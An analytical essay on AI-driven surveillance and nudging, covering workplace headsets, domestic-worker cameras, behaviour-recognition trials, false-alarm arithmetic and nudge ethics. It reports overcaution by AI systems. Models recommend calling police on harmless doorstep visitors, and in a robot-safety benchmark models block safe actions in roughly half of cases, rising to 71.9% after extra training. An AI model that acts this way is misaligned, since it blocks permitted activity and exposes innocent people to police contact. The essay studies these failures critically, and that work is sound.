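An employer has a contract with the people it observes and a stake in how they do their work. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain was testing a headset assistant in 500 US restaurants. A voice called Patty tells employees how to make menu items and warns managers when the drink machine runs low. The system can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. Burger King said it was exploring this as a way to improve service. The company told the Associated Press that it meant to coach employees: "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." It described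 the words as one signal among many.

Politeness to customers is part of the job, so Burger King may require it. Counting a few words also differs from inferring what a worker feels, which European Union law largely forbids at work. However, the company's reply describes its intentions, and a manager could use the same data differently. If one person works the drive-through for a whole shift, the count for that shift is in effect that person's score, and a manager may remember it when deciding whose hours to cut. Pooling the counts from several shifts before any manager sees them would make the company's promise easier to keep.

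An employer has authority over the job and little else. It can ask an employee to say "thank you" at the drive-through window, but what she says to a friend on her break is her own business, even if her headset is still on.

### Households

Whoever runs a household may decide which devices to install, and parents may set rules for young children for the children's sake. Neither power automatically includes setting rules for other adults in the house. A family may set standards for a live-in nanny's work, but she also lives there, so those standards don't automatically apply to her time off.

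In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists. All of them regularly encountered AI-driven devices at work and in their own homes. One live-in nanny had worked in a house with cameras in her bedroom. Another worker described a camera that could detect crying and turned to face her while she was holding the baby. Some live-in workers feared that employers would use the alerts to judge how quickly they responded, although they had no control over the settings.

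Consent gives an employer very little authority under the conditions some workers faced. Several felt unable to refuse a placement with intrusive monitoring because they might lose the job, their visa or future work. Their contracts sometimes mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", which could include a camera that detects crying. The agencies that placed them also shaped the rules. One worker said that many agencies took 20% to 30% of the first month's salary and mostly put their clients' interests first.

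The workers also saw benefits. Some valued recordings as evidence in a dispute, and one, in a house with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, felt "100% secure". The study by He and colleagues included no interviews with employers or agencies and no device inspections, so it is better evidence of how the rules affect workers than of how common these practices are. It also found unequal power inside the workers' own families. One participant's father had bought the cameras and held the only administrator account, so only he could delete or share the recordings.

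A law can even strengthen the householder's position. Jordan introduced a data protection law in 2023. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) reanalyzed 30 interviews from 2022 about smart homes in Jordan and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. They spoke to householders, domestic workers, policymakers, labor law experts and activists.

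In 2022, householders mostly justified their cameras as a matter of safety. By 2025, some cited the law: "The law does not say we cannot use cameras." Albayaydh and colleagues call this the compliance paradox, because householders were using a law meant to protect privacy to justify monitoring. The law does not clearly cover private homes, and a labor law expert said that no one checks. "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there," one worker said. Workers objected less in 2025 than in 2022, but an activist said that workers who seem to accept monitoring are often doing so to survive. Migrant workers in Jordan cannot resign or leave the country without their employer's written approval.

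The study cannot show that the law caused the change, because twelve of the people in the second round were new and households had acquired many more devices by then. But the householders' reasoning is wrong in any case. If no law covers cameras, the state may not punish the person who installs them, but the lack of a law gives the householder no authority over another adult.

### Vendors

A company that sells an ambient system also sets rules, because many customers never change its default settings. When Verkada suggests triggering a warning after 15 seconds, that is likely to become the rule in many places its designers have never seen. A vendor knows its product well enough to recommend a camera angle or a minimum picture quality, but it knows much less about who sits on a customer's steps and why.

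*From Rights to Rites* (Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers, developers, researchers and product managers who worked on Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft Azure IoT, mainly on products for India and the UK. Before a household plugs in a device, these people choose its defaults, its tone and how much it does without asking. In doing so they build in assumptions about who is in charge at home, what counts as consent and what behavior is normal. One participant's team kept the recording announcements that policy required but softened them so they would not interrupt conversation. Another participant said an assistant had become "pushy" over several releases even though nothing had technically broken.

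The teams looked for complaints, hesitation and long silences as signs that a device had intervened when it shouldn't have. This makes vendors somewhat accountable, but mostly to the people who use the product. A cleaner who hates the camera, for example, can't cancel the customer's account. In the interviews, practitioners at three large companies describe their own work, so they may make the process sound more careful than it is.

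Defaults are hardest to justify when reasonable people disagree about the right standard. One example comes from a group of engineers drafting a standard for machines that nudge people, which means steering their behavior without forbidding anything. German has separate male and female forms for many occupations, and the group worried that chatbots and robots would repeat stereotypes such as the male doctor and the female housekeeper. It imagined a phone that offers gender-neutral nouns first when someone types, and a robot that, when talking with students, tends to bring up careers that people of the student's gender seldom choose.

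Some German speakers think that using the masculine form for everyone hides women. Others find the neutral forms clumsy, or prefer the feminine form because it shows that a woman does the job. None of them has made a factual mistake that a machine could correct to settle the disagreement. The group recognized that its idea might obstruct free expression and that a neutral noun would sometimes be wrong.

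The phone is fairly easy to defend, since the writer can choose another word. The robot is more troubling because a girl who keeps hearing about engineering may not know why the subject comes up. A school could adopt such a policy after discussing it with students and parents, but the robot's manufacturer has no authority to adopt it for every school. On a disputed question like this, the manufacturer should leave the feature off until the people it affects, or an institution accountable to them, turn it on.

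### AI models

An operator can also let the model set the rule. With software like Intel's, an operator who asks "Should someone call the police?" instead of "Is there a fire?" lets the model decide what deserves a response, rather than only judge a fact.

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) asked three models both kinds of question. They used 928 videos from in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had shared on the company's neighborhood app in 2019. Each video lasted under a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators labeled 39% of the videos as showing a theft, a break-in or an attempted break-in, and the rest as showing someone waiting at a door, leaving it or talking to a resident.

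Jain and colleagues gave the models up to ten still frames from each video and a note that it showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They asked each model each question three times per video.

| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Recommended calling the police | Recommended calling the police when annotators saw no crime |
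|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | 44% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures exclude its refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the police question, so they describe a small and possibly unusual part of the sample. GPT-4 identified no crime in one video of a person standing by a door and looking at papers, but when asked about the police, it recommended calling them because the person might be stealing mail. The annotators had labeled the person a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door.

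The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of a burglary can reasonably say "probably not a crime" and still want the police to check. But this doesn't explain why Claude recommended the police about as readily for people waiting at a front door as for people stealing parcels. Jain and colleagues doubted that residents would call the police so often when nothing had happened, but they didn't test this by showing residents the videos.

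The models' answers also differed from each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer for 30% of the videos, Gemini and Claude for 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77%. An operator that switched from one model to another would therefore have changed the rule without deciding to.

Jain and colleagues then tried to work out each model's rule. They used linear regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result when the others stay the same. The factors were the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and census data about the neighborhood. Night made all three models more likely to recommend the police. Skin tone made little difference. Together the factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the answers. Jain and colleagues considered the rest arbitrary. That may go too far, because the regression didn't include clothing, facial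 expressions or objects in the picture, but nobody could have told a visitor in advance what would lead a model to recommend the police.

The results for neighborhoods, which the prompts did not mention, are harder to interpret. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police in 65% of cases in mostly white areas and 52% elsewhere, and Claude showed a smaller difference in the same direction. When there was no crime, none of the models differed significantly between the two kinds of area. But in the regression, which covered all the videos, GPT-4 and Gemini became less likely to recommend the police as the share of white residents rose. Something associated with the neighborhood affected the answers, although no operator had chosen to include it, but the effect was not consistently a bias against minority neighborhoods.

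All three models are long out of date, and the percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones. The method is still useful because an operator can ask a current model both questions about clips from its own cameras, then check whether the answers follow a rule the operator would be willing to publish.

A much better model might judge each case more wisely than a timer or a tired guard. It could notice that the woman by the shop keeps looking at her watch and is probably waiting for someone. That is a strong argument for letting a model help apply a rule, but good judgment does not give it authority. Voters can remove a legislator and a worker can take an employer to a tribunal, but a visitor has no comparable recourse against a model. Any authority the model has comes from the operator, who should write the rule and be accountable for how the model interprets it. The same applies to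 AI agents that report wrongdoing unprompted.

### The people observed

People have the most authority over rules for themselves. The care home resident who asks for a reminder after her second whiskey needs nobody's permission and can cancel it when she likes. Groups can make rules in a similar way. The domestic workers whom He and colleagues interviewed knew where the cameras caused trouble because they worked in front of them. Their practical suggestions included a break area without monitoring and a contract that requires the employer to erase recordings when the job ends.

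This authority doesn't extend to making rules for people outside the group, or for members who can't defend themselves. Shoppers might vote to remove a homeless man from the arcade, and only he would be worse off. A crowd also can't agree on a victim's behalf to ignore an assault. Agreeing on rules for a public place like the arcade is also difficult in practice because its visitors change from day to day. Shop staff, regular visitors and local youth workers can speak for some of them.

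### A test of legitimacy

Every rule-setter's authority has gaps, so an operator should check the rule itself against four conditions. First, people can find out what the rule is, who set it and why before the system responds to them. Second, the people the rule affects most have a say in it, both before and after the system starts. Third, they can avoid the system without giving up something important. Fourth, they can appeal to a person who can cancel the response and get the rule changed quickly enough to make a difference.

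People who cannot leave need more say in the rule and a better way to appeal. Publicizing the rule cannot make up for the lack of both. Iran has thoroughly publicized its hijab rule, but that does little for women who risk arrest if they object.

A rule can meet these conditions and still be a bad rule. An operator could consult everybody and still have no good reason to stop two men from kissing in an empty corridor. The conditions apply only if the behavior has already met the earlier test of justifying a response.

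Suppose local law bans smoking in enclosed public places, and the arcade's operator uses its cameras to detect cigarettes in the main hall. Suppose the operator has also set a 15-second limit on the fountain steps, using the vendor's suggested timer, because its insurer worries about falls.

| Condition | No smoking in the main hall | No stopping on the fountain steps |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can read the law, and there are signs at each entrance | No sign mentions the time limit or the insurer |
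| Voice | Voters can press for a different law | Nobody asked the teenagers, shop staff or regular visitors |
| Ability to leave | A smoker can walk to the open courtyard | The teenagers may have nowhere else that is free and dry |
| Appeal | A guard can cancel the response when the "cigarette" is a pen | The loudspeaker cannot hear an answer, and the guards cannot change the timer |

The smoking rule passes, but the rule for the steps fails every test. The insurer's concern could still be genuine, since people do trip over legs on a crowded staircase. The operator could publish that reason and ask the shop staff and a local youth club how to deal with it. They might suggest keeping one side of the steps clear and letting people sit on the other, which would prevent most falls without driving anyone away. The sign would then give the rule, the reason and the number of a duty manager who can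 switch the warning off. The operator should leave the timer off until it has done this.

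## Estimating how often the system will be wrong

The arcade's smoking rule has a good reason behind it and rests on a law that voters can change, but the system will still flag some visitors who aren't smoking. The number depends on how accurate the software is and how rare smoking is, and an operator can estimate it before connecting any loudspeakers.

### Four kinds of error

Software can mistake one object or movement for another. A visitor chewing a pen looks like a smoker, and at Kenwood High School in Maryland, software took a bag of chips for a gun. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology, studied a police trial of behavior recognition on Hamburg's Hansaplatz. Police officers told his team that the system flagged hugs as possible choking, according to the transcript of his June 2026 remarks to Berlin's state parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll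 InnSichO 19/73*, 2026).

A system can also respond to the wrong person. In the Chinese city of Ningbo, a traffic system displayed a businesswoman as a jaywalker after a camera captured her face on a bus advertisement. In the arcade, a loudspeaker reprimand addressed to "the man in the green coat" would also target any other man there in a green coat.

Sometimes the software labels an act correctly but misses the context that makes it harmless. The children who set off alarms on the Hansaplatz were kicking footballs. In the arcade, the person who stays after closing time may be a cleaner, who is exempt from the rule, and the person who runs through a staff door may be trying to reach a collapsed visitor. Sharper cameras do little about such errors, because a person running to catch a bus may look exactly like a person running away. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers'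 association, told the Berlin hearing that the real task is to recognize meaning and intention, and that nobody can buy a sensor for aggression.

The last error is a missed case. *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) describes an evening at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin traffic circle, just after police switched on behavior recognition there. A woman reached for a bag of medicines, a man shoved her shoulder, and she tried to push his arm away. No police came. Schwarzbeck could not tell from the street whether the cameras had a poor view, the software had found nothing, or an officer had looked at the scene and dismissed it. People rarely complain about an alert that never came, so an operator that counts only complaints will think its system misses very little.

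### From base rate to precision

Suppose 20 of the arcade's 20,000 daily visitors smoke in the main hall. The base rate, the share of observed people who smoke there, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the software detects 95% of the smokers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

A vendor could truthfully say that this software is right about 99% of visitors. But software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of them, so the figure is worthless here. The operator needs to know the precision, or the share of alerts that are correct:

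- 95% of 20 smokers gives 19 correct alerts a day.
- 1% of 19,980 other visitors gives about 200 wrong ones.
- 19 correct alerts out of about 219 gives a precision of 8.7%.

Written generally, with p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Detecting more smokers would barely improve precision. Even if the software caught all 20, precision would rise only to 9.1%, because the 200 wrong alerts would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 20 wrong alerts and raise precision to 48.7%, so more than half of the alerts would still be wrong.

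When the behavior is rarer, a larger share of the alerts will be wrong. If the arcade has one fight a week and its fight detector also wrongly flags 1% of visitors, the guards will get about 200 false alerts a day.

The operator also has to check whether the vendor measured the error rate per visitor or per clip. The arithmetic above assumes a rate per visitor, but one visitor can appear in dozens of clips while walking past several cameras. If the software judges each visitor 50 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of error each time, it will wrongly flag almost 5% of innocent visitors, or nearly 1,000 people a day.

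"False alarm rate" is even more ambiguous. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports that a police tender for guarding public buildings allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25%. Marx took this to mean that one alert in four could be wrong, which would be a precision of 75%. If an arcade's contract used the same term to mean that 25% of harmless visitors could trigger an alert, it would permit about 5,000 wrong alerts a day, so a buyer should write the formula into the contract.

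### How precise an alert must be before the system responds

A precision of 48.7% may be good enough for one response and far too low for another. Let B be the net benefit of responding to a real case and H the harm of responding to a wrong one, both compared with staying silent. If q is the precision, then the average alert is worth

qB − (1 − q)H

and this is positive only if

q > H / (B + H).

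For the arcade, let B be 3. A prompt that singles nobody out is a small nuisance when no one is smoking, so let H be 1. A public correction humiliates an innocent person, so let H be 12.

| Response | B | H | Precision needed | Most wrong alerts a day, with 19 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 | 1 | 25% | 57 |
| Public correction | 3 | 12 | 80% | Fewer than 5 |

A 1% false-positive rate is too high for either response. A 0.1% rate is low enough for the prompt but still much too high for a public correction, which is justified only if the software wrongly flags no more than about one in 4,200 innocent visitors.

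The operator could raise the minimum score for an alert. Suppose the software then caught only 12 of the 20 smokers but flagged just two other people. Precision would be 86%, high enough for a public correction, but the software would miss eight smokers a day. That tradeoff is reasonable for smoking but would be terrible for fights, since a missed fight can leave somebody badly hurt.

These values of B and H are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and laboratory experiments couldn't settle them, because they represent how much people mind different things. Only their ratio matters, so we can ask ordinary people an easier question: how many smokers would the system have to stop to make up for publicly reproaching one innocent visitor? An answer of four corresponds to a threshold of 80%.

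The operator shouldn't set H and B alone. It benefits from a smoke-free hall and doesn't risk being accused over a loudspeaker, so it will tend to set H too low. A vendor has even more reason to do so. The people who would suffer the errors should have the main say about H. In the arcade, they are regular visitors, shop staff, teenagers and people with disabilities. Those who breathe the smoke should have a say about B. The operator should then publish the numbers with its reasons, so that visitors can object to them as well as to the rule.

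A more basic objection is that the formula trades one person's humiliation against other people's comfort. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to face false public accusations will not accept that cleaner air on four occasions justifies one such accusation. That objection seems right, but the formula can still rule a response out, since a system that does more harm than good by its own operator's figures can't be justified. Passing the test doesn't show that the response is fair to the people it falsely accuses.

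### Behavior recognition in real places

The most useful figures come from Hamburg, though they are rough. Marx told the Berlin hearing that the software on the Hansaplatz produced 1,400 alerts during a three-month test, of which eleven were relevant to the police. That is a precision of about 0.8%. Knopp similarly reported more than 1,000 alerts with no criminal relevance and one suspected crime. He added that Hamburg's police, who collected the data, do not consider them especially valid.

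How bad a rate of 0.8% is depends on what the system does when it raises an alert. This software showed the scene to an officer, who could dismiss it, and 1,400 alerts in three months is only about 15 a day. There were about 126 useless alerts for every relevant one. If checking a harmless scene takes a few seconds, an officer might be willing to do it 126 times to catch a serious assault early. If the same software had controlled a loudspeaker, it would have reproached people at well over a hundred harmless scenes for each relevant incident.

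Markus Müller of SIRIOS, the Fraunhofer research center whose software Mannheim and Hamburg use, defended the arrangement by comparing the system to someone who calls the police emergency number. Callers are often wrong too, and the police decide what to do. The comparison works only if the officer judges the scene independently. Marx warned of automation bias, people's tendency to believe a machine's answer when they are supposed to be checking it.

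A mistaken alert can also lead to an identity check, even when the officer watching the screen sees nothing criminal. *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) points out that Kottbusser Tor is a weapons-ban zone, where the police may check people without a specific reason. The officer can therefore still send a patrol to check the person's papers.

Mannheim has used this kind of software since 2018. It turns each person in the picture into a stick figure and compares the figure's movements with examples of hitting, kicking and choking. According to Schwarzbeck, the city has a list of 15 kinds of behavior for the software to distinguish. They include dancing, hugging and cycling, because the software has to recognize harmless movements to rule them out. Müller acknowledged that the system would not respond to somebody walking through a pedestrian zone with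 a rifle raised, because nobody had trained it to. Better accuracy on punches and kicks would not fix this omission, which comes from the system's design.

The city planned the Mannheim trial for five years and then extended it by three. Marx took the extension as evidence that the trial had not worked, but it could also mean that the police found it promising. Public error counts would help to settle this, and eight years of operation should have produced them, but Knopp told the hearing that independent researchers don't have exact figures on how many false alerts the German sites produce, or of what kind.

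Berlin's system at Kottbusser Tor went live around the start of November 2026, with 30 cameras at 15 locations. *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt* (Siebert, 2026) reports that the police planned to begin with a four-week trial. That is too short to show how the software performs in summer crowds or on New Year's Eve. heise online reports that the system looks for hitting, kicking and people who have fallen, but Schwarzbeck found that Berlin has no list of categories like Mannheim's. Without one, outsiders can't tell which alerts count as errors.

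Wrong alerts will take up the time of officers who already have other duties. Berlin's interior department (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport) told parliament in *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026) that the project needs no additional police officers. The department budgeted about 4.6 million euros for equipment and running costs at the crime hotspots through 2030.

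The same department has named Alexanderplatz, one of the city's busiest squares, as another pilot area. Marx applied the base-rate arithmetic to it, assuming 100,000 passers-by and 100 to 1,000 real incidents a day. Even if the software caught every incident, it could wrongly flag only about 33 to 333 harmless scenes a day to keep false alarms to a quarter of its alerts. That requires a false-positive rate between roughly 0.03% and 0.3%, which Marx said is far lower than research on real footage has achieved. Marx's incident estimate was probably generous, and fewer than 100 incidents would lower the limit further.

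Marx wants Berlin to abandon the technology, and Müller's center develops it, so neither is neutral. Burkard Dregger, a conservative member of the parliament, asked whether the software would not simply get better. It probably will, and the calculation gives a target for that improvement that an operator can check a product against.

The French Olympic experiment ran into similar trouble. Its official evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that performance varied greatly with the site and the type of event being detected. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but poor at detecting abandoned objects, often mistaking fixtures such as benches for them. The eight types of event in the experiment mostly involve objects and crowds and are easier to define than "aggression", so the uneven results are a bad sign for harder tasks.

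London's transport authority tested software at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. The software issued more than 44,000 alerts, about 19,000 of them to station staff in real time, according to documents obtained by Wired. Many were correct or merely informative, so the total is not an error count. But the software flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare evaders. The team also had too few examples of real aggression to train it on, so they had it look for raised arms, though people also raise their arms to wave to a friend.

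### Whose actions the newer benchmarks test

Most of these trials used software that recognizes a fixed set of movements. Vision-language models could in principle understand much more of the context, and might see the football. Recent benchmarks test how well such models judge danger, but an operator has to check whose behavior the models are judging.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model judges a robot's own behavior, not a person's. The benchmark gives the model 1,092 single images and 540 short image sequences from artificially generated scenes, along with a task for the robot. The model must decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or add safety precautions. In the sequences, it may also try to recover from a failure or call a human. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right type of response, identifies any risk and proposes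 a workable action.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was fully correct on 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. It erred mostly towards caution. When the robot could safely go ahead, the model held it back in 49.2% of the single-image tasks and 42.1% of the sequences. When some safety measure was necessary, it allowed the robot to go ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks and 3.4% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra also erred towards caution, but was less restrictive.

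Further training did not reliably fix this. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, and both were fully correct more often afterward. But on sequences where the robot could safely proceed, both models now held it back 71.9% of the time, up from 10.5% for one and 47.4% for the other. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss this increase in unnecessary interventions.

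These percentages do not apply to the arcade. A robot that stops to ask about a knife loses only a few seconds, so its designers may want it to stop often. An ambient system with the same habit would interrupt people who were doing nothing wrong. The benchmark is therefore a reason to test for that habit, but it can't be used to estimate how strong the habit would be with strangers on camera.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tests judgments about robots, using videos of household accidents about to happen, such as a robot putting metal in a microwave. A model gets full marks if it raises the alarm after the danger becomes visible and at least a fifth of a second before it is too late to prevent the accident. Timing matters for ambient systems too. Müller said the Mannheim software can't prevent the first punch, only help the police arrive before the kicking starts.

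All 438 videos in HomeSafe-Bench show something hazardous, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model raises the alarm over safe behavior. A model that called every video dangerous would have a perfect detection rate. Pu and colleagues also report an "effective warning precision", but this is the share of alarms that come at a useful moment. An operator that put this figure into the formula for q would badly overestimate how often its alerts were right.

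*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a simulated home where nobody is doing anything. A model explores the home and looks for dangerous arrangements of objects, such as paper next to a stove or a knife within a child's reach. The best model scored 34.7% on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, while a human inspector scored 98.0% on a sample of the tasks. Here the models mostly erred in the opposite direction. The hazards they reported were usually real, but they missed most of the hazards in the home.

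The leading models are too cautious about a robot's next move and not cautious enough about a cluttered kitchen. An operator can't predict from either result which way a model will err about teenagers by a fountain. The home-camera study by Jain and colleagues tested judgments about strangers, but only with old models, so footage from the operator's own site is the best evidence available.

### Who gets the wrong alerts

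An overall error rate doesn't show how the risk of error varies between people. The system is likely to make more errors with people who look or move differently from those in the training footage, and the errors won't always be of the same kind.

- **Skin tone.** A camera may capture less contrast between dark skin and a dark background, particularly at night, so the software may lose track of a hand or an entire person. Someone whom it fails to see also gets no help when attacked.
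- **Disability.** A tremor can look like a repeated movement of a cigarette to the mouth. A person who uses a crutch may swing it in a way that resembles a blow.
- **Age.** Children run, tumble and follow adults closely, as they did through London's ticket gates. An older person may sink slowly to the floor without matching the software's idea of a fall.
- **Dress.** A long coat or robe hides the knees and elbows, so the software has to guess where they are.

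Müller told the Berlin hearing that the analysis is anonymous because stick figures have no sex, skin color, origin or religion. Unlike software that judges the whole picture, the steps that use the stick figures can't learn to associate dark skin with crime. But the software must first find the body in an ordinary picture, and skin tone and clothing can affect that step. A stick figure also preserves an unusual way of walking.

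There is little evidence on actual differences. Knopp said that there is essentially no information yet on the risks for people with physical disabilities or mental health conditions. The Hamburg interviews suggest that people also set off unwanted alerts when they push baby carriages, let their legs dangle while sitting, or lie down on the ground. On the Hansaplatz, the people who lie down are mostly homeless. Homeless people also find it hardest to go elsewhere, so they pass the cameras most often. The police recommendations that varied by neighborhood showed that differences can come from the place as well as the person.

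An average can hide all this because the groups with the worst errors are often small. The better version of the arcade's software has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and produces about 20 wrong alerts a day. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 visitors have a hand tremor and smoke as often as anyone else, and the software wrongly flags 2% of the ones who aren't smoking.

| Visitors | Number | Correct alerts a day | Wrong alerts a day | Precision |
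|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a tremor | 400 | 0.4 | 8 | 4.5% |
| Without a tremor | 19,600 | 18.6 | 12 | 61% |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 19 | 20 | 48.7% |

Overall precision is well above the 25% required for the prompt, but for visitors with a tremor it is far below that. They make up 2% of visitors and receive 40% of the wrong alerts. The operator should therefore apply the threshold to each group it has reason to worry about, and redesign or drop any response that fails to meet it for one of them.

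Repeated visits widen the gap. If each visit carries the same independent risk, a non-smoker with a tremor who comes every day for a month has a 45% chance of at least one wrong alert, compared with 2% for other non-smokers. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because each person makes similar movements in front of the same camera on every visit. A few people with severe tremors could set off the loudspeaker almost every time they came while the arcade's overall precision stayed at 48.7%.

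## Using prompts and nudges

Alerts from the better version of the arcade's smoking-detection software are right 48.7% of the time, well above the 25% required for a prompt. But that threshold applies only if a prompt does some good when it reaches a smoker. If smokers ignore prompts, even a perfect detector would only annoy people. The operator therefore needs to know how much prompts change behavior, and whether people could fairly object to how they do it.

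### From fixed signs to hypernudges

A no-smoking sign at the entrance shows the same words to all 20,000 visitors, almost none of whom are about to smoke. An ambient system can wait until somebody lights a cigarette, show the message within seconds, and adapt the wording to that person. Each step makes the message more relevant but requires the system to have more information about people.

Many prompts are nudges, which people are free to ignore. Verkada's opening reminder that a place is private property looks like a nudge but works partly as a threat, because an alarm follows if the person stays.

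Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described nudges that software keeps adjusting to the person. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for everyone. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps uses the car's new position and live traffic data to suggest another route. Yeung calls this kind of system a hypernudge and describes three kinds of feedback that drive it:

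1. The software changes what a person sees in response to what that person does.
2. It sends data to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else.
3. It adjusts everyone's choices in light of trends across the whole population.

(The hump is an awkward example, because a nudge isn't supposed to add much cost, and hitting a hump at speed can damage a car.)

A sign that lights up when somebody smokes is only a timed prompt. It would become a hypernudge if the system recorded that a particular smoker had ignored it, tried a different message the next time, and used the reactions of thousands of other smokers to choose a third. To do that, the system would have to recognize the smoker on each return, which is a lot of surveillance for discouraging someone from smoking a cigarette.

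Newer software can also guess at people's motives from records of what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system and tests an assistant based on it by observing 12 people's computer use for at least four days each. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the system's inferences 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an existing method. Its accuracy score was unsurprisingly somewhat lower, at 1.30 against 1.72. A guess about someone's reasons is easier to get wrong than a description of their actions. A system using a camera in an arcade would have a few minutes of footage instead of four days of records, so its guesses would probably be worse. The 12 participants had also agreed to take part, and the assistant was working for them.

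Similarly, Google Maps is mostly harmless because the driver chooses the destination. Yeung worries mainly about companies that use hypernudges to serve their own interests, and about scale. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a change to a large platform's software can affect millions of people at once.

### When steering becomes manipulation

Suppose the arcade's operator wants the teenagers off the fountain steps. After they have sat there for twenty minutes, the software gradually turns up the music and dims the lights. They leave without being told or forced to, believing it was their own idea. The operator had no good reason to intervene, but some philosophers would object to the method even if it had.

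In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom, which depends on the options people have, from autonomy, which depends on how much control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. The music leaves the teenagers with every option they had before, but it reduces their control because it moves them without giving them a reason. Hausman and Welch object to influence that exploits flaws in the way people decide. They accept information and honest warnings, which help people deliberate, and they agree that some nudges are justified.

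Sunstein, one of the two proponents of libertarian paternalism, has answered such criticism many times, most fully in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016). He argues that nobody can avoid influencing choices. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, so it may as well put the salad there. He also argues that many nudges, such as reminders and warnings, help people think. He regards an influence as manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He wants officials to nudge openly so that the public can object.

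The reply about reminders is convincing and applies to most honest prompts. The claim that influence is unavoidable is much weaker for ambient systems. A loudspeaker can stay silent, and although any music it plays must have some volume, nobody has to change that volume because five particular people have sat down.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, which typically works by exploiting the person's weaknesses. Persuasion and coercion are both open, so people know they are being influenced even when they have no choice about it. By this definition, the fading lights are manipulative but a nudge in plain view is not. Digital technology makes the problem worse because constant observation can reveal each person's weaknesses.

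Michael Klenk and others have objected that manipulation need not be hidden. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what the other person is doing. That seems right, so openness alone doesn't make a prompt acceptable. A sign that read "Your children will watch you die" would be visible to everyone and would still be a nasty thing to show a smoker. Concealment is still a useful warning, because an operator can check for it by asking whether it would be willing to post a notice by the steps saying that the music gets louder after twenty minutes.

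A general notice about cameras would not be enough. Yeung argues that people who agree to the use of their data do not waive their separate right not to be deceived. Facebook relied on its terms of service when it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Critics replied that nobody could have expected such an experiment from reading the terms. Visitors to an arcade would learn even less from a sign that says "CCTV in operation", only that someone may be watching.

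People should be able to notice a prompt and tell who is addressing them, what the operator wants and why the message has appeared at that moment. A care home resident who asked for a reminder after her second whiskey knows all of this because she set it up.

### Whether openness spoils the effect

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". Yeung gives the example of a cafeteria that posts a notice saying it has displayed healthy food more prominently so that customers will choose it. The notice makes the arrangement honest, but Yeung expects it to interfere with the nudge's effect.

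An experiment suggests that disclosing a nudge may not always weaken it much. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had one option already selected. Some participants learned about this before they filled in the form, while others learned afterward and could revise their answers. The preselected option influenced their choices despite the disclosure. People might think harder about a real directive, however, so a disclosed nudge may not always work.

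Reminders are easier to justify than preselected options, because a reminder works only if the person notices it. This reasoning doesn't cover a prompt that works on smokers only if they don't understand it, because such a prompt isn't reminding them of anything.

### How large the effects are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that the average person who got the nudge would score higher than about 67% of those who didn't. The effects varied so widely that Mertens and colleagues expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

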